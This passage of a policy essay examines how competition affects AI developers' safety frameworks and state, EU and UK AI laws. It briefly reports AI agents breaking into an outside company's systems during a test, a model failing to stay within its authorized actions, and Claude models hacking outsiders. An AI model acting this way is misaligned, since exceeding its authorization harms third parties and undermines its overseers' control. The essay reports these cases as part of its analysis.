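Laufer's model is the only one of the four in which customers pay for safety, and they judge it perfectly. If they couldn't judge safety, extra safety would bring in no extra revenue, and developers would face the problem Sinn described for states whose buyers can't judge quality.

The experiment's payoffs give a rough idea of how strongly customers would have to react to unsafe behavior. In the 10 percent version, a company that is always unsafe can expect about 109 points against a rival that is always safe, compared with 59 if it were always safe too. To remove that advantage, customers who could see the company's record would have to withhold about 46 percent of its earnings.

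A company that was unsafe in only one of nine rounds would also expect about 109 points. Customers would have to notice that single lapse and punish it just as heavily, which would be hard for a hospital choosing software. They would also have to act before the race ended and care about risks to other people.

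## What AI developers did to their safety policies under competition

AI developers publish their safety frameworks, so outsiders can see what each company promised and how its promises changed as competition grew. Customers, employees and investors can reward stricter developers, but only if enough of them want strict rules and can tell which developers have them.

### How the frameworks spread

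Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped the policy would start a "race to the top" by encouraging other companies to introduce similar policies.

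Anthropic counts its safety framework's influence on other developers as a success, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Some companies also introduced classifiers like Anthropic's, programs that block requests and answers about biological weapons.

These companies faced pressure from governments as well as from rivals. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At a second summit in Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks. The idea of publishing a policy could also spread without any customer or employee leaving a developer. Its spread looks more like the imitation that Carruthers and Lamoreaux found among governments than like a race.

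The frameworks share an outline but differ in content. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a "Critical" level for cybersecurity, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems and one for automated research, but no separate threshold for cyberattacks. A customer worried about hacking therefore can't simply compare the two companies' thresholds.

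Anthropic says its policy led it to build better classifiers, and that the stricter safeguards it activated in May 2025 were manageable. That same month, it narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders who might steal a model. Anthropic argued that so few employees were capable of this that they hardly affected the risk. Whether or not that was right, a developer that writes its own standard can relax it just as it takes effect, even without pressure from a rival.

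### OpenAI's permission to follow a rival

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy. If another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

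Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and of another change, which made it voluntary to test whether a model could spread disinformation. The second change didn't depend on what rivals did.

The condition about overall risk is more convincing for misuse than for accidents. If a rival releases a model that will help anyone plan a cyberattack, attackers can already use that model, so OpenAI could argue that loosening its own safeguards adds little danger. But if two companies each run a system with a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster by itself, the chance of at least one disaster is almost 4 percent, so the second company's carelessness adds nearly as much risk as the first's.

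The clause shows that OpenAI expected competition might lead it to lower its standards, although it doesn't show that this ever happened. A public announcement would make it easy to notice if OpenAI lowered them, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions for doing so.

### A promise that depends on Anthropic's lead

Anthropic's earlier promise didn't depend on what its competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind.

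Version 3.0 replaced this in February 2026 with promises that vary with what competitors do:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has "a significant lead" |
| All competitors near the front can make a strong case that their models are safe | To match or exceed their overall safety, and to delay until it does |
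| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row describes the kind of race that most worries people, and in it Anthropic isn't bound to wait. Similarly, in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. In the second row, by contrast, careful competitors oblige Anthropic to be careful too.

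Anthropic's main reason for weakening its promise was that pausing on its own could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic therefore acted in anticipation of a race, much as countries seem to have cut corporate taxes before many firms had left.

Anthropic also gave reasons unrelated to rivals. Its tests often left unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The research institute RAND had judged that the strongest level of security against theft wasn't yet possible and would probably require government help. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company also argued that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger a costly pause.

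The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If a model could help an expert team create a weapon far deadlier than COVID-19, Anthropic recommends that developers protect it well enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal it or get past its safeguards. For itself, Anthropic promises only to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones, apply them to more kinds of misuse, and research the threat. This gap exists partly because of the disadvantages of acting alone and partly because nobody yet knows how to build some of the safeguards.

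Anthropic also added some checks. It now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and in some cases it must let outside experts review the full report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of July 2026 excludes reviewers whose income depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. This removes one incentive that made auditors in Gujarat lenient, but Anthropic still selects its own reviewers, with the approval of a trust that helps oversee the company.

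Other changes in 2026 were mixed. In April Anthropic added that it might pause even where no promise required it, which it called mostly a clarification. By July the policy said that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. That month it also stopped giving the complete risk reports to all staff with regular clearance and required only that at least 200 employees receive them. The others still get a version with minimal cuts. Anthropic wanted to protect sensitive information, but fewer employees can now check the full evidence and object.

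Developers may also promise less for fear of legal liability where the law requires them to follow their published frameworks. Anthropic keeps a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with such laws. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that this document is weaker than the main policy and has no binding rules on how Anthropic uses its models internally.

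### OpenAI slows down after a break-in

In 2026, when developers' models were close in ability, both OpenAI and Anthropic held some work back. If competition only pushed standards down, developers should have sped up.

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI also began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. If so, a rival that skipped the monitoring could do about 20 percent more work with the same computers.

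OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it now cuts models off from the live internet during training and requires a safety review before each new stage of use. It acknowledges that the new requirements slow releases, and says its stronger safeguards date from the Hugging Face incident.

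OpenAI slowed down even though its rivals gave it a reason to keep going, so an incident and a bad test result explain its caution better than competition does. Its motives are harder to separate, because a company whose agents break into another firm must also worry about lawsuits, new laws and nervous customers. Learning from accidents also has limits, since OpenAI strengthened its safeguards only after its agents had harmed an outsider.

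### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's main delay had no such obvious trigger. On November 30, its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of building a model. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to make its behavior more reliable.

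Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models.

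*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls the six-week pause "very substantial" because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would give up almost half of it. Anthropic's policy doesn't seem to have required the pause, since its rivals were so close. The pause is therefore evidence that a developer can be more careful than its written promises require, even under close competition.

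Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. But Calvin's list of complaints includes earlier incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. Those incidents, and OpenAI's, may have made a higher standard seem necessary even if nothing new had gone wrong.

A skeptical blogger argues in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* that outsiders can't verify the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date and decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two new models on November 9. The blogger still believes something was postponed, because Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal trouble.

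The pause was also only partial. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which would make up some of the lost time.

Critics disagree about how much such a delay can achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the slowdown would probably need an international agreement. On this view, even a real race to the top between American companies would gain far too little time.

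Another risk is that a developer will race to gain a lead that lets it be cautious later. Calvin's list includes Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place", along with its deals for $500 billion worth of computing. Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety. One was holding back its Mythos model from February to June, which he said had probably used up much of a lead of several months. Both lists can be accurate, because having a lead made the Mythos delay possible, but a company that values its lead for this reason will also work hard to extend it, and its rivals will respond.

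### OpenAI matches an offer

The clearest case of one developer following another toward stricter safety policies involves outside evaluators. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

OpenAI soon announced that outside organizations could assess its models during training, in internal use and after release. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists safeguards, dangerous capabilities and serious incidents among the things they could examine. But OpenAI wanted the parties to agree on each request in advance, and it limited access to protect security and intellectual property. An evaluator with the same access as an employee could investigate an unexpected problem without negotiating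 a new request. A company can therefore appear to match a rival's commitment while offering less access.

OpenAI's quick response suggests that the rival's offer mattered, but not necessarily because OpenAI feared losing customers. Two months after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had its own reasons to welcome outside scrutiny, and both companies may have wanted to influence future laws.

Both companies have also asked for rules that bind everyone. UA.News quotes Amodei as saying that only law can ensure widespread compliance. In Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI calls for international standards, partly to solve collective action problems. If customers reliably paid more for safety, a careful developer would gain from its rivals' carelessness and have less need for such rules. The requests therefore suggest neither company thinks market rewards for safety are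 enough, although a large developer might also support rules that smaller competitors would struggle to afford to follow.

### Who rewards the stricter developer

Employees are probably best placed to reward a strict developer, because they can see what happens inside it and are hard to replace. Amodei argues that developers copy a rival's safety practices when recruits, and sometimes customers, give those practices as a reason for preferring the rival. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that such preferences are a very informative signal.

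Individual cases partly fit Amodei's account. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had jointly led an OpenAI team working on the control of highly advanced AI, resigned and said that safety had taken second place to products. He joined Anthropic later that month. OpenAI lost both a valuable researcher and an internal critic, as in Hirschman's example of parents who leave a declining school. One resignation can't show which loss mattered more. Anyone who counted all the moves between companies would still have to separate concern about safety from other motives, such as pay, colleagues and the chance to work on better models.

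Anthropic's share price is hard to interpret as a sign of how investors viewed its delay. The shares rose by about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines, according to Tech Trenches, or by 8 percent according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, which cited the Financial Times. But MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding the company to its global indexes that day, so index funds had to buy the shares regardless. Investors also already knew about a delay from the prospectus Anthropic filed on October 26, in which the company warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

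Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion in its November listing, so the disclosed delay didn't deter investors. The amount raised doesn't show whether they would have paid more or less without the delay.

A stronger test of customer demand for safety than the Capgemini study would be to offer buyers the same model with an independent safety check at one price and without it at another, and see which they chose.

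*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from late 2025 in which 272 experts assessed 24 AI risks. The experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, but thought developers and governments had the most responsibility for reducing the risks. They rated competition among developers and states as one of the two most severe risks, at 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if no further precautions were taken. These figures are opinions rather than measurements, but if the experts are right about who is vulnerable, many of the people at risk are not customers who could stop buying.

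A CEO's account of recruitment, one researcher's resignation and a distorted share price are weak evidence that anyone rewards a developer for having a stricter safety framework. None of them measures how much business or talent a developer gains by adopting one.

Independent ratings could help people choose between developers. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, graded seven developers in its AI Safety Index. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. Meta and xAI received Ds, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI received Fs.

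These grades can probably separate a developer that publishes detailed safety tests from one that publishes almost nothing. They are less useful for choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI, because a small difference in grades depends on how reviewers weigh different practices. Reviewers also rely heavily on what companies disclose, so a company can improve its grade by publishing more without becoming any safer. Embedded evaluators could check what a developer actually does, but customers could compare developers only if the evaluators examined each one the same way and published the results.

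## What states and countries did to their AI laws under competition

Governments write AI laws knowing that other governments want to attract the same companies. Between 2023 and December 2026, Colorado replaced a broad AI law with a narrower one, Utah dropped a bill, the European Union postponed part of its AI Act, and California and New York passed new laws for the most powerful models. Companies' freedom to leave is only one possible reason for each decision.

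### Companies that left or said they might

In February 2026 Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies, moved its headquarters from Denver to the Miami area. In Complete Colorado's *Palantir’s sudden exit indicates trouble ahead for Colorado* (2026), a fellow at a free-market think tank blamed Colorado's AI law for the move. Her evidence was a sentence about the law in the company's annual report.

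Palantir had put that sentence in a list of legal risks, alongside the EU's AI Act and laws in California, Utah and Texas, and didn't mention the move there. The company's one-sentence announcement gave no reason. Other explanations are plausible. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that Palantir had faced local protests over its work for the federal immigration authorities. Florida has tougher laws on protests, as the Miami Herald (2026) pointed out, and no state income tax on wages. The Colorado law hadn't taken effect, and it would have covered Palantir's business in Colorado even if the company ran it from Miami.

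The think tank fellow estimated that the state would lose $1.8 million to $3 million a year in income tax, assuming 250 to 400 well-paid jobs left. But a company can move its headquarters without moving its staff. Palantir didn't say how many people would relocate, and its new headquarters was initially in a shared office, according to Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Decamps to Miami Co-Working Space in Surprise Move* (2026).

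Threats to leave a jurisdiction over its AI rules are easier to find than departures. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a May 2023 Reuters report that OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the EU if its rules proved too strict. Within days, he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. OpenAI stayed in the EU after the AI Act passed the next year.

In August 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, answered that it would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever its offices were. Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. The warning may have influenced him, but academics and members of Congress had objected to the bill on other grounds.

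In 2025, OpenAI's leaders again discussed leaving California, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. This time they worried that the state would block the company's plan to restructure as a for-profit business. A spokesperson said the company had no concrete plans to move.

The state had unusual leverage in this dispute because OpenAI began as a charity and the attorney general supervises charitable assets in California. OpenAI agreed with the California Attorney General (2025) to keep its headquarters in the state, subject to its directors' legal duties, and to give 21 days' notice before moving them. It also agreed that its safety committee could stop a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. In return, the attorney general didn't object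 to the restructuring. The threat may have helped OpenAI get that approval, but California gained safety commitments it didn't have before.

Some companies kept products out of a market instead of moving. Meta and Apple both held back AI products from Europe in 2024, as Howell reported, and introduced them there in the spring of 2025. Meta's dispute was over data protection and Apple's was over competition law.

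None of these cases shows a developer leaving a place because of an AI safety rule.

### The contest for data centers

Companies planning data centers compare sites, and states compete openly for the investment. More than 30 states exempt data center equipment from sales tax. Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centers in the world, gave up nearly $1 billion through its exemption in fiscal 2023. The state legislature's auditors estimated in 2019 that 90 percent of the investment by companies using the exemption would have gone elsewhere without it.

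This is much stronger evidence of exit than Palantir's change of address, but the companies were responding to taxes. The location of a data center also depends on land, electricity and a grid connection, and it has little effect on which AI laws apply to the models inside. A developer that trains a model in Virginia and sells it in New York has to follow New York's rules.

*The Balkanization of American AI Policy*, an opinion piece in The Stanford Review, predicts that states will also compete by cutting regulation. It raises the opposite concern too, that a state could use new rules to extract favors from a company once it has built a data center there, because the company can't take it away. Both can happen because a company's threat to go elsewhere is credible before it builds but weak afterwards. However, a state that mistreats the owner of one data center may not get the next one.

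If Wilson is right about pollution standards, these tax breaks may even take some pressure off safety rules.

### Colorado's retreat

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the first broad state AI law. It covered "high-risk" systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan, insurance, medical care or a place at school. It required developers and the companies using these systems to run risk management programs, assess the systems' effects and take steps to prevent discrimination (Crowell & Moring, 2026). The act dealt more with fairness than with accidents or weapons, but it is the clearest case of a state weakening an AI law it had already passed.

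When Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024, he sent legislators a letter saying he worried about its effect on an industry "fueling critical technological advancements across our state" (quoted in The Colorado Sun, 2024). Within a month he, the attorney general and the bill's sponsor had promised to revise it. No company had yet left, and the act wasn't due to take effect until February 2026.

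Colorado legislators postponed the start of the state's AI act to June 30, 2026, while companies and consumer groups argued over changes. Many technology companies warned that the act would make firms avoid doing business in Colorado, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Governor Jared Polis publicly supported a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation, according to the privacy group EPIC.

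Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI act on April 9, 2026. On April 24 the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case, arguing that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It objected that the act required companies to prevent unintentional discrimination but exempted systems designed to increase diversity. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), the department had never before intervened in a case against a state AI law.

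McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* reports that three days later a federal magistrate judge temporarily stopped Colorado from enforcing the act, and that legislators introduced a replacement on May 1. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6. Polis signed it on May 14, before any court had decided whether the old act was constitutional.

The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It removes the duty to prevent discrimination and the required risk and impact assessments, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Companies must still be open about automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions, keep documentation and respect certain consumer rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Under this law, a landlord who uses software to screen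 tenants will have to tell applicants about it but won't have to check whether it treats them fairly, though older laws against discrimination still apply.

#### What changed the legislators' minds

Companies leaving Colorado can't have had much effect on its AI act. Palantir moved after almost two years of attempts to rewrite the act, and xAI challenged it in court instead of leaving. Leaving wouldn't have helped xAI anyway, because the act applied to companies that did business in Colorado.

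Fear that companies would leave probably mattered more. Governor Polis worried about the industry from the day he signed the original law, and when he approved its replacement, his office said it would "keep Colorado a top state for innovation and entrepreneurship", according to MLex's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs legislation amending state's AI law* (2026). This looks like the anticipation that Devereux and his colleagues found in corporate taxes. The effect of this fear is hard to separate from that of lobbying, because companies that lobby against a law usually also warn that they might leave.

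The effect of the federal lawsuit is the hardest to judge. A near-unanimous vote after two years of stalemate suggests that the suit weakened the old act's defenders. But legislators also had to act before their session ended in mid-May or let the act take effect on June 30. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) notes that the governor had been asking for a rewrite long before xAI sued. Most likely, lobbying and worry about investment made a rewrite probable, and the lawsuit weakened it or sped it up.

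Nobody can say whether Colorado got rid of wasteful requirements or useful protections, because the old act never took effect and left no record of what it would have cost companies or how much discrimination it would have prevented. Advance estimates were poor. The US Chamber of Commerce projected that differing state AI laws would cost $53.7 billion. The blogger lockestep1776, in *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine*, supports a single national standard but rejects this figure because it extrapolates from one model of the Colorado act, which borrowed an assumption about venture capital from a study of European privacy law. Legislators who can't check such claims are in the position Barney Frank described to Lamoreaux.

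### Pressure from Washington

A federal government can make strict state laws costly even if no company moves. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists its main tools:

- The attorney general sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
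- The Commerce Department publishes a review of state laws that conflict with national AI policy.
- States with such laws lose part of their federal broadband grants, namely the money not needed for building networks.

Trump's order resembles the grant cuts in Brennan and Buchanan's tax cartel, except that it penalizes states for regulating more, not for taxing less. If the order works, states will end up with similar, light rules, and a company will gain little by choosing one state over another.

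The earlier example of a footloose developer shows how this can change a state's decision. With only two states, each suffered harm of 40 from a lax rule and gained 10 from hosting the developer, so it preferred the strict rule. If the federal government also withholds 35 from any state with the strict rule, a state gains 45 by dropping it, which exceeds the harm of 40, so it drops the rule. Large jurisdictions usually have more reason to protect their residents, but a large enough penalty from a higher level of government outweighs it.

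A president can't repeal state laws by executive order, and Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, argues that he can't ban state AI regulation that way either, Broadband Breakfast reports. The Commerce Department's review was due by March 11, 2026, but the department hadn't published it when the Justice Department joined the Colorado case, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In July, after Colorado had repealed its act, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law overrides acts like it.

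#### Utah's transparency bill

Informal pressure was more effective in Utah. HB 286, by Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, would have covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. Those earning at least $500 million a year would have had the heaviest duties, including publishing a safety plan and, if minors were likely to use their chatbots, a child protection plan. The bill would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

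Fiefia's main argument was about competition between developers. He told the House that a company had rushed out a chatbot to beat a rival by two weeks, ignoring its own safety protocols, and that a teenager who used it had died by suicide.

A Utah House committee approved the bill unanimously. On February 12, 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent Utah's Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo about it. The office called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda, but gave no legal reason and named no clause to change. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, had said that regulation "should be left to the states" (Mintz, 2026).

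The House majority leader then had the bill set aside during the floor debate, and it never got a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). Broadband Breakfast says the bill died in the Senate, but the radio station's account is more detailed. The House speaker said he understood the administration's concerns and that legislators would keep studying the subject.

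No developer is known to have threatened to leave Utah over the bill, and the sequence of events suggests that the memo was the cause. Companies may still have pressed their case in Washington, where it would have been harder to notice than in Salt Lake City.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the White House had also contacted legislators in other Republican states. Some of them pushed back. More than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states had already asked Trump in March to ease the pressure, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). In June Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote. Voters may have had other reasons for choosing him, but opposing the White House on AI evidently didn't stop him from winning.

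### California and New York add rules

While Colorado and Utah retreated, two larger states enacted AI safety laws. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, both require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Utah's bill was broadly similar.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Utah HB 286 |
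|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Never passed |
| Computing power used in training | More than 10^26 calculations | The same | The same |
| Annual revenue for the heaviest duties | More than $500 million | The same | At least $500 million |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |

Neither California nor New York requires developers to hire an outside auditor. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required annual audits, while SB 813 later made independent assessment voluntary. California therefore settled for less than its legislature had first approved, but its rules are stricter than they were in 2024.

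New York went through something similar. The AI bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban, cut the maximum fines and brought the text closer to California's law. She praised the result as a common benchmark for the country's leading technology states. This fits Magnuson's race to the middle. California's law made it easier for New York to pass one, but it also gave opponents a milder alternative to point to.

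#### When the shorter deadline wins

The two states kept different reporting deadlines. A developer that discovers an incident covered by both laws must report it to New York within three days and to California within 15. Because the developer has to investigate and write up the incident for New York first, it gains little from California's extra time. *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine* concludes that New York has in effect set the deadline for companies based in California, and that California's 15-day rule has no practical force.

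The developer still has to send California its own report, and the two laws may not count exactly the same events as incidents. California also has a much shorter deadline for emergencies, requiring the developer to tell the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Which state is stricter therefore depends on the kind of incident.

A developer couldn't avoid either deadline by moving. If it left San Francisco for Austin, it would still have to report to New York and California unless it gave up its customers in both states. The same market-access mechanism produces the California and Brussels effects, and it probably explains why the threats to leave California in 2024 and 2025 came to nothing.

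The laws are also fairly easy to obey. Most large developers had published safety frameworks before either state required them, and Anthropic supported SB 53. A developer would gain little by leaving, so the fact that developers have stayed doesn't show that they would stay under a more burdensome rule, such as a long mandatory delay before release.

Some differences between states reflect politics more than competition, which Carruthers and Lamoreaux would call sorting. Texas counts an AI system as discriminatory only if someone intended it to discriminate, whereas Illinois also holds employers responsible for unintended effects in hiring. The same hiring tool can therefore be legal to use on applicants in Houston but not in Chicago. A company can't avoid the stricter rule by relocating, because the rule depends on where the applicant is.

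### How many state laws there are

Few state AI bills become law and fewer still regulate companies, although supporters of a national standard often cite the total of more than 1,000 bills a year. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* describes an Institute for Family Studies survey that found 276 AI-related state laws enacted between 2023 and 2025. Only 33 of them, or 12 percent, regulate how private businesses develop or use AI. The rest do things like fund research, create task forces or set rules for government agencies.

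The article counts 26 such laws in 2025 alone. If both figures use the same definition, states passed only seven in the previous two years, so the number is small but growing quickly. That growth is hard to reconcile with a general race to the bottom.

But a count of laws gives a short disclosure rule the same weight as Colorado's original act. It also misses bills that legislators dropped or never wrote because they feared losing companies. A similar count would also have missed the northern states' caution over child labor.

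### Europe and Britain wait

The EU postponed a large part of its AI Act, even though it has the strongest market-access rule. The main duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and lending, were due to start on August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect. It moved some of these duties to December 2027 and others to August 2028, the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

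The European Commission said the delay was needed because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. But it also presented the change as part of a program to simplify regulation and make European companies more competitive. Palantir told its investors that the proposal was "aimed at streamlining regulatory obligations". Abiri also mentions the influence of the Commission's wish to catch up in AI and of American pressure on allies to deregulate.

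It isn't possible to tell how much missing standards and concern about competitiveness each contributed to the EU's delay. If missing standards were the only reason, the delay is little evidence about the effects of competition, and a government that waits for workable standards may end up with better rules. No major developer had left over the act, so if competitiveness was the main reason, the EU was responding to a fear that investment would go elsewhere. In either case, people who apply for jobs and loans will wait up to 16 months longer for the act's protections.

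The EU weakened only some of its AI rules. The duties for developers of general-purpose models had begun to apply in August 2025, before the Omnibus, which added bans on AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent or sexual images of children.

Britain has not passed the binding rules that the Labour Party promised before the 2024 election for companies developing the most powerful AI models. In January 2025, while launching a plan to use AI for economic growth, Prime Minister Keir Starmer said Britain would test and understand the technology before regulating it. The government's AI update of September 2026 lists no bill to introduce those rules. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

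This could be a sensible way to avoid a bad rule, as Howell would argue. Competition could also have discouraged a law before anyone wrote it. Britain has more reason than the EU to worry about developers staying away, because they would lose less by leaving its smaller market.

### The argument about China

Many of the official worries about competitiveness concern China. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that China could benefit from "regulatory arbitrage" created by individual American states. The term usually means moving to a place with lighter rules, but OpenAI meant that state laws would be easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones, so they would slow only the American companies.

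OpenAI's argument has some merit, because a state can fine a Chinese company that sells a service to its residents but can do little about a model that anyone can download from abroad. How much this matters depends on how much the rules slow American developers down. Publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents take a tiny share of the resources that go into training a leading model. The argument would be much stronger against a rule that delayed every release by six months.

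In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri, a law professor in China, calls giving up safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it depends on three assumptions: that a lead in AI lasts, that regulation substantially slows developers, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. He disputes the first by noting that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. If rivals can catch up that fast, permanently weaker rules give a country only a brief advantage, and each country is left with its own dangerous systems as well as its rival's.

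The shrinking gap also supports the other side, because if the United States is only a few months ahead, even a short delay could erase its lead. Some officials believe that a brief lead at the right moment could be decisive.

Abiri's claim that good regulation often helps innovation is less well supported. He says that investment flows toward regulated markets, but rich countries tend to have both more regulation and more investment, so the regulation may not be attracting the investment. He also cites a review of environmental rules that found they generally had small effects on competitiveness. That evidence is more useful, but it comes mostly from manufacturing, where being a few months behind a rival rarely matters as much as AI developers think it does in their industry.

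## What a minimum safety standard does to competition

A government that fears losing developers to a laxer rival can ask for a common minimum standard, or floor, instead of weakening its own rules. Supporters of competition object that a floor removes some of the choice that keeps governments in check. Economists first worked out how much choice a floor removes, and who loses it, in the case of taxes.

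### A minimum tax can help both countries

In *Jeux Sans Frontieres*, Kanbur and Keen (1993) modeled two countries of different sizes that tax the same goods. Shoppers cross the border if the tax they save is worth the trip. The small country sets a lower tax because it collects little from its own few shoppers and can attract many from the large one.

These numbers are invented but follow the model. The small country has 100 shoppers and the large one has 400, and the trip costs a shopper between 0 and 12, depending on how far away they live. Each government sets whatever tax raises the most revenue, given the other's tax.

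| | Small country's tax | Large country's tax | Shoppers who cross | Small country's revenue | Large country's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 6 | 9 | 100 | 1,200 | 2,700 |
| Minimum tax of 8 | 8 | 10 | 67 | 1,333 | 3,333 |
| The same tax of 8 in both | 8 | 8 | 0 | 800 | 3,200 |

Both countries gain from the minimum tax, even though it forces the small one to charge more than it wanted. The large country responds by raising its own tax to 10, so the small country stays cheaper and keeps two thirds of its foreign shoppers. If the large country had stayed at 9, the small country's revenue would have fallen to 1,067.

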